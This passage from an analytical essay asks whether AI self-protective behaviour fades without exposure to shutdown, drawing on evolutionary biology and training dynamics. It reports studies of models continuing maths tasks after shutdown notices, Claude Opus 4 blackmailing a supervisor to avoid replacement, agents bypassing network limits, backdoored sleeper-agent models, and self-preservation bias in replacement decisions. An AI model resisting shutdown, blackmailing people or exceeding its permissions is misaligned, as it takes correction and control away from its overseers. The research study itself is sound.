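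KataGo had faced strong opposition throughout its training, but not this attack, and it had no defence. It resembles the Hawaiian goose, which is wary of hawks but not of mammals. The result fits the prediction that a defence does not develop without exposure to the threat. But losing a game is different from being interrupted, and KataGo's training already rewarded winning. KataGo could not recognise the danger, so its defeats are not evidence about whether an agent that does recognise a shutdown would try to prevent it.

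In December 2022, KataGo's official training began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. That is a small share, but the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023. Very little exposure seems able to produce a defence when the training games include the danger directly. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of games at a superhuman setting, using a slightly different ring.

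Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair after more training, along with two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different design of network, in case the original design was to blame. They then trained adversaries against the repaired programs. The table gives results for programs that searched 65,536 positions per move:

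| Repair | Games lost to a ring attack |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different network design | 78% |

The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and defend against them all about equally well, but a program that had learned to handle one kind of ring could still lose to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version that worked without a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and then lose far more, and it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

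This counts against the prediction that one threat can sustain defences against others. If training against one ring doesn't protect a program from a slightly different ring, it seems unlikely to protect it from an entirely different danger. But the multipredator hypothesis is about maintaining defences that animals already have, and KataGo had no defence against the new rings to maintain. The repairs also gave some general protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the program after nine rounds of repairs. The adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

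### Old opponents in self-play

In self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, a threat can also disappear after the agent has learned to deal with it. As the agent changes, its earlier versions drop out of training, and it may lose the ability to beat them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent whose opponent plays rock learns to play paper. The opponent soon plays paper too, so the agent learns scissors, and then rock. At each stage the agent beats its latest opponent but would lose to an older one, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

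DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program that defeated professional players at the video game StarCraft II, had a training system designed partly to prevent this. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the designers wanted to reduce "cycles between strategies". The main agent played against itself and a league of other agents, chosen according to how often each one won. These opponents were mainly the agent's own past versions, according to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023). Two other types of agent searched for weaknesses, one in the main agent and the other in the whole league. The league resembles a haven that keeps some predators, except that the old opponents return unchanged.

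This approach appears to work. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which built a similar league for StarCraft II, reports that choosing opponents this way let its agent consistently surpass its past versions. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) still trains a poker program against its past versions, because the program cycles through different strategies as it trains.

Designers' use of a remedy is only indirect evidence that agents forget. The Go experiments provide more direct evidence, although they concern the ability to attack rather than defend. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against increasingly strong versions of KataGo. The finished adversary beat the strongest version but did poorly against the early version it had started training against, which a less trained adversary had been able to beat. So it had lost a skill after it stopped training against the opponent that required it.

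Tseng and colleagues found the opposite. In their nine rounds, each new adversary could still beat the versions of KataGo from earlier rounds, even after its training data no longer included any games against them. The defending programs also kept their defences against earlier adversaries, but their training data still included games from every round, so they were still being trained against those threats.

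The skills probably conflicted in one case and not in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that each version of KataGo has its own weaknesses, and learning to exploit a new one may have displaced the earlier method. In the nine rounds, the newer ring attacks also worked on older versions, so nothing in training favored losing the skill. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, because the agent can't learn the new answer without giving up the old one. This kind of forgetting is closer to selection against a trait than to relaxed selection.

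The off-switch grid would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train an A2C agent until it reliably pressed the button, then set the chance of interruption to zero and continue training. The detour would now reduce the agent's reward by four points without any benefit, so the agent should stop making it, although the last few presses might take a long time to disappear. If the grid instead had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which crossed the button, pressing it would not reduce the reward, and the agent would have no reason to stop.

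## Does an unused behavior decay in a neural network?

Mutation gradually breaks the genes behind an unused defense, but gradient-based training doesn't damage weights at random in this way. Whether a network loses an unused behavior therefore depends on what else changes its weights.

### Selection and gradient steps

Biologists predict how selection will change several traits at once with the Lande equation:

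change in average traits = M × f

Here f lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and M is a table of how much each trait varies in the population and which traits vary together. For a single trait, and counting only the variation that parents pass on, this is the breeder's equation (R = h² × S) in other symbols. A gradient step that raises reward looks very similar:

change in weights = η × f

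Now f lists how steeply reward rises with each weight, and the step size η takes the place of M.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats both as cases of one formula:

change = M × f + b + noise

The bias, b, covers steady changes that don't come from the slope of performance. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, which splits the change in any average into a part due to some members becoming more common and a part due to the members themselves changing. He describes the formula as a way of sorting change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. It would hold whatever evolution and training did, so it isn't evidence that an island population and a neural network will behave alike.

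When a defence stops affecting fitness, or a behavior stops affecting reward, the M × f term no longer changes it unless it is tied to something that still matters. Any further change has to come from bias or noise. Animal populations have plenty of both, from mutation and drift. Gradient steps are noisy too, because developers usually calculate each one from a small random sample of the data. But if no example in the data affects a weight, the weight stays where it is no matter which examples are sampled.

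An unused behavior can persist because of how gradients are calculated. In a simple network, the gradient for a weight is the signal arriving through that connection multiplied by an error signal from further along. Suppose a unit becomes active only when the input contains signs of a coming shutdown. If the training data contain no such signs, the unit's output is always zero, so the gradients for the weights leading out of it are also zero and those weights never change. In a common type of unit, the weights leading into it don't change either while it is inactive.

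Most units in a large language model respond to many things, so few of them stay inactive through a long training run. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient can move a weight almost as far as a large one. A behavior that is unused during training may therefore still change, but only because its weights are also involved in something else.

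### Wallabies with neural networks

In *How does the presence of predators influence the persistence of antipredator behavior?*, Blumstein, Bitton and DaVeiga (2006) used a gradient method to teach neural networks to recognise predators, and then let the networks evolve.

Each network took a picture of 10 by 10 squares and gave the probabilities that it showed a bird of prey, a harmless bird, a dog-like predator or a harmless plant-eater. Its 100 inputs fed seven hidden units, which fed the four outputs. The researchers trained it on pictures with up to 10% random noise, using BFGS, an algorithm that follows the gradient and also estimates how the slope changes. They stopped when its answers were within 1% of certainty.

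They then copied the weights into the "genomes" of 30 simulated wallabies, and no wallaby learned anything after that. The wallabies fed in a meadow surrounded by safe cover and shared with 14 other animals. A wallaby fled from any approaching animal that its network classified as a predator, and fleeing used energy. After 50 time steps, the survivors produced enough young to replace the dead, and those with more energy produced more young. Random mutations altered the young's weights. This cycle repeated for 500 generations.

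The researchers varied the mutation rate (0.0001 or 0.001), the energy used in fleeing (1.5 or 15 units, compared with 0.1 per time step to stay alive) and whether the birds of prey moved faster than the ground predators. Some simulations had both kinds of predator, while others had one or neither. A harmless animal of the same type replaced each missing predator. In every generation, the researchers tested how well the networks classified the original pictures.

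For each of 160 simulations, they calculated the average and spread of these scores over the 500 generations. They took a shift in the average as a sign of directional selection and a wider spread as a sign of relaxed selection. The table gives the size of each effect as a partial eta-squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. The lower figure in each range is for recognising ground predators and the higher is for recognising birds of prey.

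| Factor | Effect on average recognition | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate | 0.172–0.221 | 0.202–0.274 |
| Energy used in fleeing | 0.016–0.037 | 0.019–0.043 |
| Presence of any predator | Not significant | 0.014–0.016 |

More mutation made recognition worse and more variable. Removing every predator made recognition slightly more variable but did not significantly worsen it on average. At still higher mutation rates, the networks lost all ability to tell the animals apart, and changing the energy used in fleeing did not restore it.

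The simulation exaggerates the importance of mutation. Blumstein and colleagues acknowledge that their mutation rates were very high, and in a population of only 30 wallabies, chance would often have outweighed selection. The effect sizes also depend on the settings compared, and the two mutation rates differed tenfold. Averaging over all 500 generations gives the early ones, when the networks had barely mutated, as much weight as the last. Recognition was also still somewhat useful without predators, because a wallaby that mistook a harmless animal for a dangerous one wasted energy running from it.

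The researchers also see some support for the multipredator hypothesis, but it is weak. The presence of one particular kind of predator had no direct effect and only small effects in combination with other factors (0.017 to 0.020). The results section describes these as effects on recognizing ground predators, while the discussion describes an effect on recognizing birds.

The simulation is more informative about what must happen for a network to lose a behavior. If the mutation rate had been zero, every wallaby would have carried the same weights for 500 generations, and recognition would have stayed as good as at the start, with or without predators.

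### Training by mutation and by gradient

A fairer comparison would give the same network the same tasks and change only the method of training. Recent work on language models comes close to this. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many copies of a model, adds small random numbers to all the weights of each copy and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well:

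change in a weight = α × average over N copies of (score × random change)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the program rescales the scores so that an average copy gets zero. If a weight has no effect on the score, its random changes ought to cancel out. With a limited number of copies they never cancel exactly, so the weight takes a small random step each round. After T rounds it has typically drifted by:

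α × √(T / N)

More copies mean less drift, just as genetic drift is weaker in a larger population.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO, a standard form of gradient-based reinforcement learning for language models. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and gradient steps make its better answers more probable. The researchers trained a model with about four billion weights on four tasks, one after another.

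Hoy and colleagues ran the evolution strategy with an α of 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds per task. If nearly all the movement was random drift, the formula gives a total movement (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of about 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. With GRPO the figures were 1.0 and 1.8, although the model learned the tasks about equally well. They also show that, in idealised versions of the two methods, weights drift in directions that don't affect the reward under an evolution strategy but don't move in those directions under gradient descent.

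The experiment also shows what happened to a skill after training on it stopped. The first task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and the other three covered mathematics, chemistry and reading. The researchers repeated the sequence with a smaller model from another family, Llama:

| Model and method | Countdown score after learning it | After three more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, evolution strategy | 74.5% | 64.9% |
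| Qwen, GRPO | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama, evolution strategy | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama, GRPO | 37.8% | 40.3% |

Llama lost about half of what it had gained under the evolution strategy, while neither model lost anything under GRPO. The Llama figures come from a single run of each method, and the Qwen runs differed widely by the end, so the size of the losses is uncertain. The later mathematics task may also have given the models some practice in arithmetic, but it would have done so under both methods.

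The results for other abilities are less clear. On a broad test of knowledge, the Qwen model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. In one of the three GRPO runs, training on chemistry greatly changed the model's answers to the reading questions, so gradient training can also affect tasks other than the one being trained.

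A closer parallel to relaxed selection appears in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained a small language model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. With an evolution strategy, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. The model was losing an old skill without getting better at the new one, much as a population loses a neutral trait. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. These results cover one model and one older skill, but they suggest that constant random change causes much of the decay of unused traits.

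### Weight decay

Ordinary training has its own source of steady loss. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step to stop weights from growing larger than the task requires. In Frank's formula it belongs to the bias. With decay strength λ, a weight that receives no gradient changes like this:

w(new) = w(old) × (1 − η × λ)

Gradient steps keep rebuilding the weights that are in use. The others shrink by the same fraction each time, like the share of working copies of an unused gene under mutation, and take this many steps to halve:

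steps to halve = ln 2 / (η × λ)

*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the weights AdamW produces as a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count for more. Training algorithms also keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, but each gradient's influence on it fades quickly. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives the influence of a gradient from *a* steps ago as βᵃ, so if β is 0.9, less than 1% is left after 44 steps.

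According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), developers of language models typically set λ to 0.1. The time an unused weight takes to halve then depends on the step size, which developers call the learning rate:

| Learning rate (η) | Steps to halve |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | About 23,000 |
| 0.00001 | About 690,000 |
| 0.000001 | About 6.9 million |

The learning rate in the top row is plausible for pretraining. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) used rates of up to 0.001 for a small language model. The lower rows are closer to the rates used for reinforcement learning on a finished model, for which Hoy and colleagues tried 0.000001 to 0.00003 and chose 0.00001. Pretraining can run for more than a million steps, which is over 40 halvings at a constant 0.0003. A weight that training stopped using early on would be close to zero by the end. In Hoy and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model went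 through 200 questions 20 times for each task, which is at most 4,000 steps. If λ was 0.1, weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight by no more than 0.4% over those steps.

These figures assume a constant learning rate. Developers usually lower it during training, which slows the decay. In tests with the AdEMAMix algorithm and a standard one, models forgot a batch of text much more slowly towards the end of training. The researchers think the falling learning rate is probably the reason, though they also suggest that later updates may conflict less with what the model has already learned.

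Rounding can stop the decay. Some programs store weights in a compact format called bfloat16, which cannot represent a change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight. Weight decay at the settings in the table removes at most 0.003% per step. Unless the program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, each reduction is lost to rounding.

Even when weights halve, the behavior that depends on them may not become half as frequent. A language model gives each possible output a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which depend on the gaps between the scores. If one response scores 4 points more than its only alternative, the model chooses it 98% of the time, since e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) is 0.98. Halving the weights in the final layer cuts the lead to 2 points and the probability to 88%. If the program always picks the highest score, its choice stays the same. The lead shrinks further when the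 weights halve in more than one layer, because the signal shrinks in each. Halving them in two successive layers cuts the lead to 1 point and the probability to 73%. But many networks rescale the signals between layers, which can cancel much of the shrinkage.

Weight decay is also not the main cause of forgetting in pretraining. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how long language models kept the advantage they gained from test questions added to their training text. Including the questions four times raised the score of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, by 17 percentage points on average. A further 25,000 training steps on other text removed 87% of that gain. In a much smaller model, even questions that had appeared 144 times eventually gave no advantage. The models forgot faster than they would have from weight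 decay alone.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that many large models have probably forgotten the particular texts they saw at the start of training. Test questions that reappeared throughout training left the strongest trace, even compared with questions that appeared near the end. The answer to a test question is also much narrower than a general behavior, so a general behavior that many texts encourage throughout pretraining should last much better than a memorised answer.

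### Shared weights and interference

If models forget faster than weight decay can explain, the new training must be altering weights that the old behavior also uses. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* gives an estimate of the effect. In the notation of *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, one step of new training changes the error on an old skill by about:

change in old error = −η × (g · U)

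Here g is the gradient of the error on the old skill, and the new training moves the weights by −η × U. The dot means multiplying g and U entry by entry and adding up the results. If the old skill and the new training involve different weights, every product is zero and the old skill is unaffected. If they share weights, the sum can be positive or negative. A positive sum means the new training also improves the old skill, while a negative sum means it makes the old skill worse, which is called interference.

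Shared weights are the counterpart of genes that affect several traits, and they can preserve a behavior as well as damage it. An agent that avoids shutdown by spotting an obstacle and planning a way around it uses abilities that ordinary tasks also require. Training on those tasks would preserve most of what the behavior depends on, even if nobody ever threatened to switch the agent off.

The amount of interference depends heavily on the kind of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings so that a poor choice of settings would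 not decide the result. They then tested abilities that the training had not targeted, such as general knowledge and programming.

At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement kept nearly all of their older abilities, while the models trained by imitation often lost a good deal of theirs. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small improvement from imitation came with a sharp loss of other abilities.

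To find out why, the researchers looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original:

KL = average of log(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is the probability of an answer under the original model, and p is the probability of the same answer under the new one. The average is over the answers the original model would give.

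The closest examination of this used a small network that had learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. When the network was trained further on the digits alone, it became worse at recognising clothing. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

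This weakens Abdi and colleagues' explanation that evolution strategies cause forgetting because they move so many weights so far. Distance alone predicts forgetting poorly, at least in this small network. Hoy and colleagues' account fits both findings better. They suggest that a model can move far in unimportant directions without harm, and that its general abilities suffer only beyond a certain distance.

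Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the source of its training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already tends to give. Imitation can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever have given. When the researchers trained the small network to imitate the correct digit labels that would change it least, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the training method matters mainly because it affects how much the model's answers have to change.

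*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internals of a model of the same size and finds a similar contrast. Imitation taught the new task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the model's circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. The paper also reports that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

These results suggest that if a language model picks up a self-protective tendency in pretraining, later reinforcement learning that never involves shutdown will probably leave much of it in place. The evidence is indirect because the experiments measured abilities, such as answering questions correctly, and a tendency to act in a certain way may be easier to change than an ability. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested only models of moderate size, and they don't yet know why larger shifts on one task disrupt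 others.

### Behavior that training never triggers

A more direct test is to give a model a behavior that appears only under a particular condition, then train it further without that condition. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) did this with language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to behave normally in most circumstances but undesirably when a specific cue appeared. Several standard kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the undesirable behavior, although the models looked much like ordinary ones when the cue was absent.

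This is what we would expect from gradient descent, since nothing in training penalises a response that stays inactive. The ground squirrels around Lake Tahoe have also kept an unused defence, but they have done so despite constant mutation. A fine-tuned network faces no such mutation, and its training may last only a few thousand steps.

The second step of the island inference is therefore weaker for networks than for animals. An absence of threats can prevent a defense from forming, but it does little by itself to remove an existing one. A network loses an existing defense only if using it lowers reward during training, or if later training overwrites the weights it depends on. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the conditional behavior into their models, so their result shows that such a behavior can last but isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

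## Where does self-protective behavior in language models come from?

A language model can become self-protective without anyone deliberately training it to. People who fear death wrote nearly all the text that these models learn to predict, and that text includes decades of fiction about computers that resist being switched off. This is the main difficulty for the comparison with island animals. A model fresh from pretraining is more like a lizard that has just arrived from the mainland, with its inherited wariness intact, than one whose ancestors have lived on an islet for thousands of years. The tameness of long-isolated populations is therefore a poor guide to how such a model will behave.

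A newly arrived lizard is also an imperfect comparison, because it inherits wariness itself, while a model learns to predict descriptions of wariness. The model also learns to predict descriptions of people who retire happily, soldiers who follow fatal orders and computers that switch off when asked. So pretraining gives a model many possible responses to a shutdown, and later training and the situation affect which one appears.

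Researchers have offered four explanations for the self-protective behavior they see in tests. A model may be imitating characters who want to survive. Its instructions may leave unclear whether it should finish its task or stop. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for finishing tasks despite obstacles. Or it may work out that it can't reach its goal once someone switches it off. More than one of these can be true, but each suggests a different way to make the behavior less common:

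| Explanation | What should reduce the behavior |
|---|---|
| Imitation of text | A different story, or a different character for the model to play |
| Unclear instructions | A plain statement of which instruction comes first |
| Reward for finishing tasks | A shutdown that comes after the task |
| Reasoning about means | A goal that doesn't require the model to stay in operation |

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

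*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, published in 2025 by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, with a later version in 2026, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

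The models in those runs had no instruction to accept shutdown. Adding one cut the rate of resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair reading of the runs in which models were told to allow shutdown, but it is less convincing for the runs without that instruction. In those, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time, and people who deploy a model may well forget to mention shutdown. Thorstad also points out that this is a single study of a single task, in which continuing to work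 harmed no one.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether the instructions caused the resistance to shutdown in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately called for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. This standard is stricter than Palisade's, since a model that first looked at its files and then accepted shutdown would fail.

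| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice, with no instruction about it | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, plus a warning that Gemini will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival instinct, which should be strongest when the model faces deletion and shouldn't disappear once the maths is finished.

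Gemini's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In runs where Gemini was told to allow shutdown but did not comply at once, its reasoning always included a need to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The researchers compare the situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the puzzle is to get around that rule.

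This also complicates Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own result. If Gemini's output reflects an assumption that the threat is part of a game, its perfect compliance when threatened with deletion may not show how it would respond to a threat it treated as real. They accept that their environment can't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and they don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's clearer instructions did not remove all resistance, and they were less effective than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's even in the DeepMind environment. One difference is that the DeepMind wording included an instruction to keep calling for the next task. Without that instruction, Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently as its way of accepting shutdown.

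A reader of the post objected that the original instruction was not very ambiguous, since someone who had agreed to give up their pen during a maths quiz if anyone came for it would not normally hide the pen. The objection has some force, because unclear instructions explain why the models faced a conflict but not why they so often resolved it by carrying on. A model could just as well treat an unclear instruction as a reason to stop.

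### Rewards for finishing

Reinforcement learning could explain why models tend to keep working. Training on maths or coding rewards a model for correct answers and working programs. When a command fails or a file is missing, the model gets more reward for working around the problem than for giving up. After many such episodes, it may respond to a shutdown notice as another obstacle. Palisade's researchers also attribute most of the resistance they saw to something like a drive to finish the task.

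This explanation matters a great deal to the island inference, because it means self-protection could arise from training that contained no threats. Ordinary obstacles would favour a general response that also works against a danger the model has never met, just as living with eagles may preserve a wallaby's fear of foxes.

Most of the evidence is indirect. The models' compliance after they had finished the maths fits the explanation well, but it would also fit a model that was following its instructions in order. Recent reports show models crossing other limits to complete their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally. They were aimed at finishing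 the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

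These figures make it plausible that a strong tendency to finish tasks can override a limit, though none of them measures how often models resist shutdown. The difference between OpenAI's two models suggests that the strength of this tendency depends on training. But a reward for finishing tasks can't easily explain self-protection in a model with no task to finish.

### Blackmail and the power of a story

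In the most famous example of self-protection, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* cites a rate of 84% from the model's 2025 system card, while Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* gives a rate of up to 96% under similar conditions. Anthropic's larger 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" found such behavior in models from across the industry.

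In one variation, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and stated that the replacement would have the same goals as the current system. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted in a reader's reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some doubted that the replacement had the same goals, or simply declared self-preservation critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

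The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks people project their own fear of death onto machines, offers a simpler explanation in an essay for Human Progress. He argues that the models were continuing a story. Their training text contains plenty of scheming office workers, and almost every detail in the emails pointed towards blackmail. Sympathetic colleagues even wrote about the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares this to putting a model in a romance novel, where it would write romance. The philosopher Mariana Lins Costa makes a related criticism of Anthropic's study in *The Ghost in the Grammar* (2026), arguing that researchers' habit of attributing intentions and feelings to AI systems affects both how they design their tests and how they interpret the results.

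Anthropic's later research supports much of Boudry's account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally encouraged it, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or it might have come from pretraining and gone uncorrected by safety training. They now think the third cause is largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, without tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation that looked like the start of a dramatic story, the model defaulted to acting like the AI characters in its pretraining text.

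Researchers tested this idea by changing the name of the AI character. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The story explanation predicts this, since Anthropic's safety training was about a character called Claude. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name leaves much of the behavior unexplained.

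The researchers also took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on fiction about AI characters who behaved well. The stories totaled 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and were not specifically about blackmail. After the same basic conversation training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

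This is the best evidence that text affects self-protection, since the researchers changed the text and measured the result. It doesn't prove that science fiction caused the original behavior, because stories about well-behaved machines might suppress a tendency that came from somewhere else. A more direct test would be to pretrain one model with stories about hostile machines and another without them.

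Kutasov and colleagues' case against the other two causes is weaker. They found that models became better behaved during reinforcement learning, which they take as a sign that rewards did not cause the problem. But the tasks were designed to make models harmless, so the result is little evidence of what happens when developers reward a model for finishing thousands of coding tasks. They also say that their methods probably would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

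Even if Boudry is right that role-play causes the behavior, it doesn't follow that the behavior is not alarming. He accepts that role-play can do real harm, and a company can't always prevent its emails from resembling a thriller. He also writes that today's language models are completely indifferent to interruption. That fits an ordinary chat, but it is hard to reconcile with models that kept solving maths problems after a shutdown notice. The maths test had no affair, villain or grieving colleagues, although Gemini often supplied a kind of story itself by treating the notice as part of a puzzle in its reasoning.

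Readers of the Human Progress newsletter debated the point with a different example, an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and then blow itself up. One side argued that the drone would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody programmed one. The other replied that it would still have to preserve itself until it reached the target. Both are right about the drone, because protecting itself during a mission doesn't require an instinct that lasts beyond the mission. The blackmail test in which the model had no explicit goal is harder to explain this way.

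### One decision from two sides

A test with little plot offers another way to assess whether imitation explains self-protective behavior. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a routine business decision about whether to replace one AI system with another. Each of the 1,000 scenarios listed the systems' scores on three to five standard tests. The newer system always had a higher average score, with a lead of up to five percentage points and typically about two.

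The researchers gave every model each scenario twice, with the same scores both times. They described the model as the system already in use in one version and as the proposed replacement in the other. A model that based its recommendation only on the scores should give the same one in both roles, whether or not it favored the upgrade. The researchers' "self-preservation rate" is how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but replacing it when it was the new one.

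Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%:

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Most of the bias isn't noise. A model that picked its answers at random would show the bias 25% of the time, so the lower rates need some care. But it would vote against itself in both roles just as often, and the researchers say that this was extremely rare.

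The bias was strongest when the new system's lead was below two percentage points and weakened as the lead grew, which suggests that it affects close decisions more than clear ones. It persisted, though, when keeping the old system was an explicit security risk. Models in the role of the old system often brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, while models in the role of the replacement dismissed the same costs and described the small improvement as an important advantage.

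This bias may not be self-preservation. The test detects favouritism towards whichever system the prompt calls "you", and the measure depends partly on the proposed replacement recommending itself, even though it isn't facing shutdown. People who write about their own product or job tend to argue for it, so a model that imitates them would show the same pattern without any concern about being switched off. The effect of framing also fits imitation. Describing the successor as a continuation of the old system reduced the bias, while describing the two as competitors increased it.

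The same team found that models favour relatives within their own product line when the comparison uses real test results. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) reports that other researchers have studied models that act to preserve a different model. Loyalty learned from human writing might explain why a model would protect another, but an instinct for its own survival wouldn't.

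GPT-5.2 showed the bias at three times the rate of GPT-5.1, but general ability did not predict the bias, so more capable models won't inevitably have high rates. Migliarini and colleagues credit safety training for the low rates in Claude. They have a good case, because Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its own misalignment tests, including some in which the AI could sabotage someone's work to avoid being shut down. These two models' low scores are therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave without such training.

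### Does more thinking lead to more self-protection?

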